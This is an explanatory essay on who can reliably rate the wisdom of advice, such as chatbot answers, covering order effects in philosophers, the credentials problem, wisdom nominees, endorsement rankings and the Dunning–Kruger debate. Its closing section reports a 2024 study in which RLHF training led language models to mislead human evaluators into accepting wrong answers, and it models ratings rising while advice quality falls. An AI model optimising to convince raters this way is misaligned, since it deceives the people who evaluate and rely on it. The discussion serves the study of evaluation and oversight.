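Philosophers' ratings of advice on hard moral questions should not depend on accidents such as which case they read first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups for order effects, which are changes in judgment caused only by the sequence of the cases.

Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who read Switch first tend to accept diverting the boxcar and condemn pushing the man. Those who read Push first also tend to condemn the push, but they judge diverting the boxcar more harshly. The order shifted the philosophers' judgments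 about as much as everyone else's, both in these cases and in the others, which concerned moral luck and the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. It is a standard explanation of why one may divert the boxcar but not push the man. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62 per cent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, compared with 46 per cent after reading Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per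 cent.

Schwitzgebel suspects that many of these philosophers judged the cases first and then picked a principle to fit. If philosophers rate advice in the same way, the reasons they give for a score may be rationalisations.

The second experiment gave philosophers a better chance to use their expertise. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other half.

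Everyone judged the Switch case and one other, either Push or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Of all participants, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same moral rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when it came second. With the trapdoor, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The researchers found no significant evidence that order affected philosophers less than other participants, or that reflection helped. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike rose from 26 to 56 per cent, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that ethicists are more affected by order.

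Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can save 200 for certain, or take a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. In the first scenario they read, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 79 per cent when it was about deaths, compared with 43 and 83 per cent of the other participants. If one answer tells Joyce that she will keep half of her savings and another that she will lose half, the difference in wording can apparently sway even a judge with a doctorate in philosophy.

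The earlier finding that order affects whether philosophers endorse the Doctrine of the Double Effect was not replicated. This time, 59 per cent endorsed it when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, which is not a significant difference. The evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments of cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

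### How far the defence of philosophers goes

Some philosophers have answered such findings with the expertise defence, the claim that training protects philosophers from the biases researchers find in the public. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. Horvath and Wiegmann, in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), remark that it may only have delayed the challenge, because researchers can easily run the same tests on philosophers. Results since then have been mixed. In a broader experiment on five well-known biases, expert ethicists still showed some of them but did slightly better than lay people.

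Trolley cases may also be an unfair test, because they leave out nearly everything a real adviser would ask about. Sam Rickless, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests that readers who see Switch first may notice mainly that the boxcar changes course, while those who see it after Push may notice mainly that someone acts. Both features are morally relevant, which would make the shift in judgment easier to understand, but a reliable judge should notice both in either order.

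A better defence of using philosophers as judges rests on their skill at assessing arguments rather than on their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. They also cite Livengood and colleagues, who found that philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Philosophy may attract people who are already good at this, but that doesn't matter to a researcher who is looking for skilled raters.

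Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word usually prompts but the context rules out. However, they were just as prone as the undergraduates to a closely related bias in reading comprehension.

*Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) defends a stronger position, rejecting the common view that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. It argues that if philosophers understand a problem better, they should also judge it better, other things being equal. This is plausible, since someone who has noticed that Answer A ignores the children's grief is better placed to decide whether to follow it. But other things may not be equal, because a philosopher may understand every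 consideration in a case and still give too much weight to the one they read first.

In a global survey, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, philosophers widely agreed that their profession is better at analysing moral matters but were more divided over whether it is also better at judging them. Most still believed it was better at both. People's opinions of their own profession are weak evidence of its skill, but these agree with the experiments.

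Researchers can therefore ask philosophers to name the flaw in an answer instead of scoring it for wisdom. Philosophers did a similar job when they wrote criteria for *MoReBench*. If a philosopher writes that Answer A overlooks the option of hiring a manager, anyone can confirm this by rereading A, which isn't possible with a score of 4 out of 7. To pick out the philosophers whose verdicts are good, researchers would need an independent way to recognise good verdicts. Researchers should also vary the order of the dilemmas and answers between raters. Order can still affect each rater, but it won't bias the whole panel in the same direction.

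### Which judge for which part of the advice

The table below divides the work along these lines. The row for teachers, counsellors and coaches is the least certain, because Kumar and colleagues did not compare them with lay raters. No row covers whether the advice as a whole is wise. Advice can pass every check and still be wrong for Joyce. But if it fails one, for instance by recommending help she cannot afford, the adviser has to correct it even if it passes the others.

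| Judge | Can assess | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | Clarity, tone, and whether the advice gives any direction | Specialist facts, safety, and circumstances missing from the text |
| Advice-seeker | Fit with her own circumstances and values, and whether the advice tells her anything new | Facts outside her experience, and the interests of others whom her decision affects |
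| Clinician, lawyer or accountant | Factual errors within the field, and how likely and serious the harm would be if she followed the advice | Facts from other fields, and how much the field's concerns should count in the decision |
| Teacher, counsellor or coach | Whether people in a similar position usually manage to carry out such a plan | Medical, legal and financial claims |
| Philosopher | Weak or contradictory arguments, and options or interests that the advice overlooks | Practical facts, and the final verdict on a hard case |

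## Whether only the wise can identify the wise

The table doesn't list anyone to judge whether the advice to Joyce is wise as a whole. A wise person seems the obvious choice, but researchers would first have to find one. If it takes wisdom to recognise wisdom, they would need a wise person's help to do that.

### The circular argument

Set out in steps, the problem looks like this:

1. A wisdom rating is trustworthy only if the rater is wise.
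2. We can know that a rater is wise only through a trustworthy rating of that rater.
3. So every rating that we know to be trustworthy depends on an earlier one, and no rating can be the first.

Even if both premises of the argument are true, a panel may consist of wise people who give excellent ratings, but nobody could show that it does. A company that trained a chatbot on the panel's ratings would therefore be relying on luck to have chosen wise raters.

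An early version of this question appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has defined temperance as the knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates argues that such general knowledge would not help, because to test a doctor you have to ask him about health and disease, then check whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Only someone trained in medicine can check that, and in the same way any craftsman can recognise only a "fellow-artist", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation.

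Socrates overlooks that people who know no medicine can still see whose patients recover, so they can compare two doctors by their results. Advice to someone like Joyce is harder to judge by results, because a good outcome may have little to do with the advice.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi applied the difficulty to morality in 2007 and called it the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's moral advice, so they have no reason to look for another expert. Everyone else needs advice but can't tell whether advice about a complicated case is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. Cholbi's argument doesn't depend on whether moral experts exist. Some philosophers deny that they do, and *A plea for moral deference* treats this denial as the most basic objection to relying on other people's moral judgment.

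Cholbi's division between experts and everyone else seems too sharp. People tend to reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's, so even a wise person has a reason to seek advice. And someone who can't settle a complicated case can often settle an easy one. If an adviser tells Joyce that she should move in with her son without asking him first, she can see that something is wrong without being a moral expert. But easy cases help people spot bad advisers more than excellent ones, because nearly every adviser gets them right.

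### Whether a rater has to be wise

Premise 1 sets a higher standard for raters than their task requires. A wise adviser has to think of the options, work out what matters and reach a decision. A rater who compares two finished answers starts with much of that work done. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that it arguably takes less expertise to decide between competing answers than to answer the question oneself, partly because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. Answers A and B both assume that Joyce's son could use some help, so a rater can accept that and look at how each answer builds on it.

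How much less expertise a rater needs depends on the answers being compared. If a third answer told Joyce to sell her business today, before speaking to her son, almost any adult could rank A above it. But if a fourth answer told her to hire a manager for six months and rent a flat near the children, a rater comparing it with A would have to weigh the risk to the business against the children's needs, and might have to know nearly as much as a wise adviser. Premise 1 is therefore false as a general rule, but it comes closer to the truth as the answers get better.

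A more plausible premise is that a rating is trustworthy only if the rater is competent at ranking answers of that kind. Researchers can test this competence without first finding a wise person. They could copy Answer A and add one fault, such as describing the business as an old one that Joyce is tired of, when the problem says she has just opened it and was looking forward to it. They only need to know that the change makes the answer worse. A rater who often prefers such copies, or who changes their mind when the two answers swap places, is not competent to rank such answers.

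The test covers only the faults that its designers can think of and agree on. A rater might spot every one of them and still give too little weight to the children's grief. Passing shows that someone isn't careless, but researchers would need other evidence that they weigh hard choices well.

A good rater also doesn't need to live wisely. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* contrasts two ideas of a moral expert. One is an analyst or consultant who helps other people reach an informed view, and the other is a virtuous or wise person who consistently judges and acts well. Someone who has ruined their own marriages may still be an excellent judge of marriage advice. Cholbi argues that the usual account of moral expertise requires too little, because it would count a person as an expert even if they were indifferent to their own advice. A rating panel needn't exclude such a person, even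 though their indifference may be a good reason not to call them wise.

### What a layperson can check about a rater

According to premise 2, only another wisdom rating can show that a rater is wise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, looks for other evidence. He imagines a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and cannot become an expert before deciding. Goldman traces the problem to *Charmides* and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

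A novice often can't check an expert's claims but may be able to follow a debate between two experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. Levy replies that well-prepared debaters will beat genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. His objection is especially strong for wisdom ratings, because a rater who explains their scores fluently may only be good at explaining.

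Goldman also suggests asking "meta-experts", people who know who the experts are. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* points out that this knowledge is itself expertise in a separate, very specific subject. If so, a person could be good at identifying wise people without being wise, just as a football scout can recognise talented players without being one. Premise 1 would then be false, which would break the circle, but researchers would still have to find the people who have this skill.

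Bias is easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A researcher doesn't need to be wise to find out whether a rater works for the company whose chatbot is being tested. But this only helps to exclude raters, because a person with no stake in the result can still have poor judgment.

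Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something other people don't, and a novice can work this out without becoming an expert.

Advice contains some predictions of this kind. Answer A implies that a business closed in its first months is hard to reopen, and a researcher could test this by following a few hundred such businesses. Raters who had marked down advice with false predictions would then have a good record. But Joyce also has to decide whether her independence is worth fewer afternoons with her grandchildren, and no later event will show everyone the right answer. Track records can therefore establish that a rater knows a lot about life, which is the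 first of the Berlin criteria. They provide little evidence of how well the rater weighs one value against another, so Cholbi's problem is hardest to avoid there.

Levy has a more general objection to Goldman's list. He accepts that people use these kinds of evidence, often successfully. But he argues that such evidence only lets us extend trust from sources we already trust to new ones. To learn anything from a meta-expert, for example, we must already trust the meta-expert. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem and promote better trust instead.

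If he is right, researchers have to start from some judgments about what is wise. They already have good reason to trust some, such as the judgment that Joyce should talk to her son before she sells her business, and they can use these to choose raters for somewhat harder cases. But people who start with bad judgments will choose raters who share them, and Goldman's evidence won't necessarily correct the mistake.

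### People nominated as wise

Another way out is to ask people whom they consider wise. Exemplarism, a theory by the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, supports starting there because it holds that we can point to admirable people before we can say what makes them admirable. She compares this with how people used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical composition. They meant stuff like *that*, whatever its nature turned out to be. In the same way, a wise person is a person like *that*, and we find out what wisdom is by studying the people we admire.

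On this view, we pick out such people through admiration, provided that it survives reflection. If we learn that a much-loved village doctor was cruel to his family, we may admire him less and no longer count him among them. We can begin without a definition of wisdom or a trustworthy rating, and we can discover early mistakes later. By contrast, Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the best moral theory. If he is right, people who want to find an expert seem to need some idea of which theory is best, which is harder than naming someone they admire.

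The comparison with water is imperfect because chemists could test a clear liquid without relying on what people called it, while the available tests for wisdom rely on human raters. A community that admires confident old men may therefore keep admiring them however long it reflects. Exemplarism gives researchers a place to start but doesn't guarantee that reflection will correct early mistakes.

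Psychologists first used nominations to check their own tests. The Berlin group had reason to suspect that its criteria favoured psychologists. *What predicts wisdom-related performance* compared 36 female clinical psychologists with 54 highly educated women in other professions and found that training and practice in clinical psychology predicted scores better than any measure of personality or intelligence. Clinical work may make people wiser, or the criteria, which psychologists wrote, may have favoured people who talk about problems as psychologists do.

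Baltes, Staudinger and colleagues (1995), in *People nominated as wise*, tested distinguished people whom others had named as wise and compared them with older clinical psychologists and two highly educated control groups, one old and one young. The older nominees did as well as the clinical psychologists, who had been the best performers in earlier research. The nominees excelled on a task about existential life management and on the criterion of value relativism. Up to the age of 80, older participants did as well as younger ones.

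The researchers concluded that any bias towards psychologists does not stop other people from reaching the top scores. They were right to be careful, because the tie does not rule out a bias. If the nominees were wiser than the psychologists, criteria that unfairly helped the psychologists could also have produced a tie.

Judith Glück and colleagues recruited less distinguished nominees for *How to measure wisdom* (2013). They asked newspaper readers and radio listeners in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate particularly wise people they knew, but not themselves. They received 82 nominations, and 47 of the nominees took part. The 123 controls came mostly from a random sample of people in the province.

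Everyone filled in three questionnaires about themselves and answered a Berlin problem about what a person might do if they realised they had not achieved what they once wanted. To save money, the researchers scored the Berlin answers of only 47 controls, matched to the nominees by age and gender. The table's last column gives each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

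| Measure | Nominees' mean | Controls' mean | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (1 to 6) | 4.62 | 4.27 | 0.7 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (1 to 4) | 3.35 | 3.07 | 0.9 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.60 | 0.6 |
| Berlin problem (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 2.62 | 0.5 |

The nominees scored higher on all four measures, and all the differences were statistically significant. But the two groups overlapped a great deal. If the Berlin scores roughly follow a bell curve, a nominee picked at random would score higher than a control picked at random about 65 per cent of the time. The nominees' average of 3.17 is also below the middle of the scale, so most of them were not wise by the Berlin standard.

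Education may explain part of the gap. About 38 per cent of the nominees had a university degree, compared with 9 per cent of the matched controls, and the nominees also had larger vocabularies. After the researchers adjusted for both, the differences on the questionnaires hardly changed, but the difference on the Berlin problem was no longer quite significant (p = 0.057). Perhaps people who speak well impress both neighbours and Berlin raters. Or education may help people to become wise, in which case the adjustment removed part of a real difference. With 94 people, the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

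Using the Berlin test and nominations to check each other is somewhat circular, but the two methods work quite differently. A neighbour may have known the nominee for 20 years, while a Berlin rater sees only a transcript and a list of criteria. If both methods were useless, there would be no reason for their results to agree even slightly. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that they detect something in common, although that may not be wisdom.

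The nominators are lay people, so they may be no better at recognising wisdom than the lay readers who accepted inaccurate medical advice. They do have more evidence, since a neighbour may have seen what happened after someone took the nominee's advice. But Glück and colleagues warn that the nominators differed greatly in how well they knew their nominees, which limits what a nomination can show.

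Fame and eloquence can also attract nominations. A bishop who gives good sermons is more likely to come to mind than a quiet bookkeeper whom three families rely on for advice. In Goldman's terms, a nominee may be only a "reputational expert", someone widely believed to be an expert. This problem was probably greater in the Berlin study, whose nominees were distinguished people, than in Carinthia, where anyone could nominate an acquaintance. Researchers could reduce it by asking each nominator to describe a time when the nominee's advice helped someone.

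The study may also have missed modest people. Glück and colleagues expect truly wise people to be unlikely to call themselves wise, so some of the 35 nominees who did not take part may have stayed out because they thought the description didn't fit them.

For anyone recruiting raters, the most important objection is that a wise person may not rate well. In both studies, the nominees answered problems and other people scored the answers. A woman whose neighbours bring her their troubles may give excellent advice after an hour's conversation, yet not know how to score a stranger's 200 words from 1 to 7. She may also mark down good advice because it isn't what she would have said. Wisdom nominees are still worth trying as raters, because they probably know more than most people about what makes a life go well. But they would have to pass the same tests as everyone else, such as spotting a fault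 that researchers had put into an answer.

### Raters who endorse one another

Researchers could also have raters judge one another and give more weight to those whom trusted raters trust. This is circular, but mathematics can sometimes resolve the circularity. Google's PageRank, for example, treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it. Inspired by such ranking methods, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in *Eigenmorality* (2014) that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. He also suggested that a good decision-maker is someone whom many other good decision-makers consider good.

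Calculating such a ranking starts with giving everyone the same score. In each round, a person's new score is the sum of the previous scores of everyone who endorses them. People with high-scoring supporters rise, which makes their own endorsements count for more in the next round. After many rounds, the proportions between the scores usually stabilize.

Take five raters in two groups. Each member of a group of three endorses the other two members, and each member of a group of two endorses the other. Nobody endorses themselves or anyone outside their group. If everyone starts with one credit, the scores develop like this:

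| Round | Each member of the three | Each member of the two | Share of all credits held by the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |

An eigenvector is a set of scores that keeps its proportions from one round to the next, and its eigenvalue is the number by which each round multiplies the scores. If only the group of three has credits, its scores double each round, so the eigenvalue is 2, while if only the group of two has credits, its scores stay the same and the eigenvalue is 1. The method uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which gives all the weight to the group of three.

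This calculation does not depend on whether anybody is wise. The result is the same even if the three are flatterers and the two are the best judges in the country. A commenter on Aaronson's post raised this point by asking whether the method would simply find the largest group of people who believe each other. Aaronson himself gives a similar example, in which 98 per cent of a population are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2 per cent, who are cruel in return. His measure rates the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

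A group's score depends on how many endorsements its members exchange as well as on its size. If everyone in a group gives and receives the same number of endorsements, the eigenvalue is that number. Five people in a ring, each endorsing only the next, would have an eigenvalue of 1 and would lose to the group of three. The method therefore favours people who praise their colleagues freely, but wise people may well be sparing with praise.

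If each rater instead has to divide their credits equally among the people they endorse, all five raters tie. Each member of the three receives half a credit from each of the other two, and each member of the pair receives one whole credit from the other, so everyone still has exactly one credit after every round. Researchers have to choose between these rules, and they can't use the rules themselves to decide. Aaronson accepts that choosing a version of the measure is itself a moral judgment, a point he also finds in Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex*.

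Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts helps explain what has gone wrong. Suppose one candidate in ten is wise, and an observer endorses 80 per cent of wise candidates and 40 per cent of the others. An endorsement then raises the chance that a candidate is wise from 10 to 18 per cent. If a second observer with the same skill judges independently and agrees, the chance rises to 31 per cent. If the second only repeats the first, it stays at 18 per cent. On Goldman's account, another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Members of a closed group who would endorse one another regardless fail this condition, however many there are.

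In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that this principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers have to choose whom to follow. If they chose their leader after listening carefully to several candidates, their choice may be evidence of the leader's merit, even if they have repeated everything the leader says ever since. This reason wouldn't apply to the group of three unless its members had chosen one another for their judgment.

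Most philosophers in the global survey *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* thought well of their own profession's moral expertise. They may be right, but even if they were wrong, a panel with more philosophers than clergy and nurses could still rate its own moral expertise highly.

Endorsements from outside a group are more informative. Suppose one of the three raters also endorses one member of the pair, with the original rules and all other endorsements unchanged. Once the proportions settle, each of the three has a score of 1, the newly endorsed rater has two-thirds and her partner has one-third. This one endorsement raises the pair's share of the total from zero to a quarter. Aaronson hopes that something like this would help minorities in a real society, because support from respected members of the majority would give the minority's views more weight.

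He doesn't claim that any such ranking could be the ultimate basis of morality, but he points out that Google's ranking isn't the ultimate basis of importance either, and people still find it useful every day. He concedes that Google has an advantage because people link to web pages for many reasons besides raising the pages' rank, so the links contain real information. If people endorsed one another only to decide whose opinion counts, they could choose the result they wanted and then claim to trust whoever would bring it about.

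The same would happen on a rating panel whose members knew that their endorsements decided who stayed on it. Researchers would do better to find out whom each candidate's relatives and colleagues went to for advice the last time they had a serious problem. Those people had a reason to choose a good adviser, and they made their choice before researchers began recording such choices.

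## Whether people can recognize advice wiser than their own

A panel may pass every test of care and competence even if none of its members could have written the best answer it rates. If a chatbot one day gives Joyce better advice than any of them could, its score will depend on whether they can tell that the advice is better.

### Producing advice, recognising it and following the reasons

Few people who read about Joyce would think of hiring a manager for six months and renting a flat near the children. Some of those who didn't think of this plan would see its merit as soon as they read it, because it lets her help her son without closing the business. The rest might see it as an expensive way to put off the decision, and change their minds only when someone explained how much Joyce would learn in six months about her son, the children and the business.

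Producing good advice, recognising it immediately and recognising it after hearing the reasons for it are three different abilities. People who can't produce good advice can still rate it, even if they need to hear the reasons first, as long as researchers explain those reasons. Rating fails only when people still can't tell that the advice is better after hearing the reasons.

### The double burden

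*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known argument for pessimism. It argues that when people lack a skill, the same gaps in knowledge that lead them into mistakes stop them from noticing those mistakes or noticing when someone else has done better. Grammar is the clearest case, because you need the same knowledge to judge whether a sentence is correct as to write a correct one. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) makes the same claim about constructing and judging logical arguments. If advice works like grammar, nobody can recognise advice much wiser than their own.

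Kruger and Dunning tested this by giving 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. On average, the weakest quarter scored at the 10th percentile, below about nine in ten students, but guessed that they were at the 61st.

Four to six weeks later, the 17 weakest and 19 strongest students came back and graded five other students' tests, which covered the whole range of scores. The correlation between each grader's grades and the true scores averaged .66 for the strong students and .37 for the weak ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

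Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The strong students raised their estimate from about the 70th to the 80th percentile, since they could now see that other people had found the test harder than they had. The weak students went from the 61st to the 65th, which was not a significant change. They had just read several tests better than their own, but either they hadn't noticed or they hadn't concluded that their own rank was lower. Dunning reports a similar result for medical students who watched videos of their classmates interviewing patients. The best interviewers then raised their opinion of themselves to match their supervisors' opinion, while the worst did not change theirs.

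A correlation of .37 is poor, but it means the weak students could still sort the tests to some extent. When they went wrong, they presumably marked a correct answer as a mistake because it broke a rule they wrongly believed in. The same could happen with advice. A rater who is sure that family always comes before work will mark down Answer A for telling Joyce to keep the business, even though that may be its best feature.

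In the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan, Dunning extends the argument from self-knowledge to judgments of other people. He speaks of the "predicament of the flawed evaluator" and claims that people often fail to recognise high competence, or even genius, in those around them. He says this harms advice-taking, among other activities.

Newer experiments suggest that a rater who knows too little may be more likely to accept bad advice than to turn down good advice. Dunning described them in a 2025 talk, which appears in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). One group of people judged whether scientific headlines were true, and another group judged headlines that stated the opposite. If people had no leaning either way, the shares who believed a headline and its opposite would average 50 per cent. The average was usually well above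 that, so people lean towards believing what they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

### The statistical critique

Critics argue that much of the Dunning–Kruger effect comes from how researchers measured it. According to an article published in both Fortune (2023) and Scientific American, the original studies asked students to compare themselves with other students, which greatly exaggerates how far the bottom quarter overestimate themselves.

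Another objection is regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include people who had a bad day. Bad luck lowers their scores but not their opinion of their own ability, so they seem to overrate themselves even if they know themselves quite well. Most people also think they are above average, which widens the gap between self-rating and score for low scorers and narrows it for high scorers.

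Dunning replies that when he and his colleagues estimated how unreliable the tests were and corrected for it, the overestimation barely shrank. Weak students also overestimate how many questions they got right, which doesn't involve comparing themselves with anyone. In an interview with OpenMind magazine, Powell's *David Dunning* (2024), he adds that critics tend to focus on the first two of the four studies in the 1999 paper.

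On tasks that people consider hard, however, Burson and colleagues found that the weakest performers accurately rated themselves low, while the strongest misjudged their rank. Dunning objects that these experiments relied mainly on trivia questions, where people usually know when they have no idea of the answer.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for wisdom ratings, because someone can greatly overrate their own advice and still rate other people's advice well. The relevant result is the difference between .37 and .66, which regression to the mean explains poorly because the students were grading other people's tests. But this evidence comes from only 36 students, who graded five tests each, and the difference was barely statistically significant. And the tests were of grammar, which has settled rules.

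Kruger and Dunning limit the argument to fields in which knowing how to do something is enough to be able to do it. A basketball coach may understand the game perfectly but be unable to dunk, and art appraisers can judge fine calligraphy that they could not produce. Giving advice takes no special physical skill, so the argument could still apply, but raters at least don't have to come up with the options themselves.

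### When checking is easier than finding

People may be able to recognize advice wiser than their own, because they can often check a solution they could never have found. Suppose you want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. Finding them by hand may take half an hour, but if someone suggests 89 and 97, you can check with a single multiplication. A crossword answer that you couldn't think of is obvious once a friend reads it out, because it fits both the clue and the letters you already have. Many students can follow a proof line by line that they couldn't have discovered themselves.

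People who can't see what they have missed may well accept it when someone points it out. Dunning describes two experiments he ran with Deanna Caputo that suggest this. In one, people searched for words in Boggle puzzles. They had no sense of how many words they had missed, so the number didn't affect how well they thought they had done. Once the researchers told them the number, they took it into account. In the other, graduate students in psychology criticised the methods of four studies in which the researchers had planted flaws. The flaws the students overlooked didn't affect how they rated their own work, but when they learned what those flaws were, they lowered their opinion of their skills, except for skills to do with their own research.

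In each of these cases there is a test that takes less skill than the search. Some parts of an answer to Joyce allow a test like that:

- **A fact that the rater had missed.** If an answer mentions that Joyce's son could claim a public subsidy for child care, the rater can look up the rules.
- **A conflict that the rater had not noticed.** An answer may point out that Joyce can't both run a shop on weekdays and collect the children at three o'clock. Anyone who reads her plan again will see the problem.
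- **An option that the rater had not thought of.** If her son and the children could move into Joyce's house, she might keep the business and see them every day. A rater can go through the things that matter to her and compare this option with the others on each.

Checking an option works best when the option is at least as good as the alternatives in every respect, because the rater then has no trade-offs to weigh. But if the move means the children have to change schools a month after losing their mother, the rater has to decide how much that matters.

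It is also much easier to confirm that a suggestion improves an answer than to confirm that no suggestion could improve it. A rater can see that hiring a manager is a good idea once an answer mentions it. If no answer does, the rater has to think of it alone, which takes the same skill as giving good advice. Two answers that leave out the same good idea can therefore both get high marks.

Checking advice is sometimes harder than giving it. An adviser can write in five seconds that most small businesses never reopen after a closure, but a conscientious rater could spend a day finding out whether that is true.

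The pessimists' comparison with grammar fits best when an adviser has to weigh one good against another, because a rater can't check that judgment in the same way. Suppose a wise adviser rightly concludes that Joyce's independence should count for less this year than the children's need of her. A rater can confirm that the adviser considered both, got the facts right and was consistent, but can't use a subsidy rule or a calendar to check whether the adviser gave each the proper weight. A rater with a cruder sense of how much each matters will see only a conclusion they disagree with. The adviser's reasons may not change that, because they depend on the sense that the rater lacks.

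### A rater with a ceiling

A simple model shows what happens when advice is better than its raters can recognize. Suppose the true quality of advice runs from 1 to 10, and a rater can distinguish quality only up to level 5, so any better advice looks like a 5. The rater also unintentionally awards up to one point for style.

| Answer | True quality | Quality the rater sees | Points for style | Rating |
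|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but charming | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Good and polished | 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Excellent but plain | 8 | 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The rater correctly puts the weak answer last. But the rater chooses between the other two on style alone, and ranks the answer of quality 6 above the answer of quality 8. Adding 99 raters with the same ceiling and taste would not change the result.

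In practice, ceilings are probably softer than this. Suppose the rater notices a tenth of each point above level 5, so that the two better answers look like 5.1 and 5.3. The polished one still wins, by 5.9 to 5.6, once style points are added. But adding raters with different tastes can now help. If half the panel likes plain writing as much as the other half likes polish, each answer averages 0.55 points for style, and the excellent answer wins by 5.85 to 5.65. Researchers therefore have a reason to recruit raters with different tastes, even if none is wiser than the rest.

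The model understates how wrong raters can be. In it, raters see an excellent answer as merely good, but Kruger and Dunning's weak students probably took some correct answers for mistakes. The model also gives each rater a single ceiling, while a real rater may have a high ceiling for facts, which they can look up, and a low one for weighing one good against another.

The ceiling does the most harm in training. While a chatbot's answers are below level 5, better advice gets higher ratings. Once they reach level 5, only changes in style raise the ratings, so further training on them keeps adding style. If improving the style lowers the quality, for instance by removing an honest warning that spoils the tone, the advice can get worse while its ratings rise.

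### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for tasks with correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The study tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

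In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

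The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which were similar to the quick tests the evaluators tended to write.

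| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

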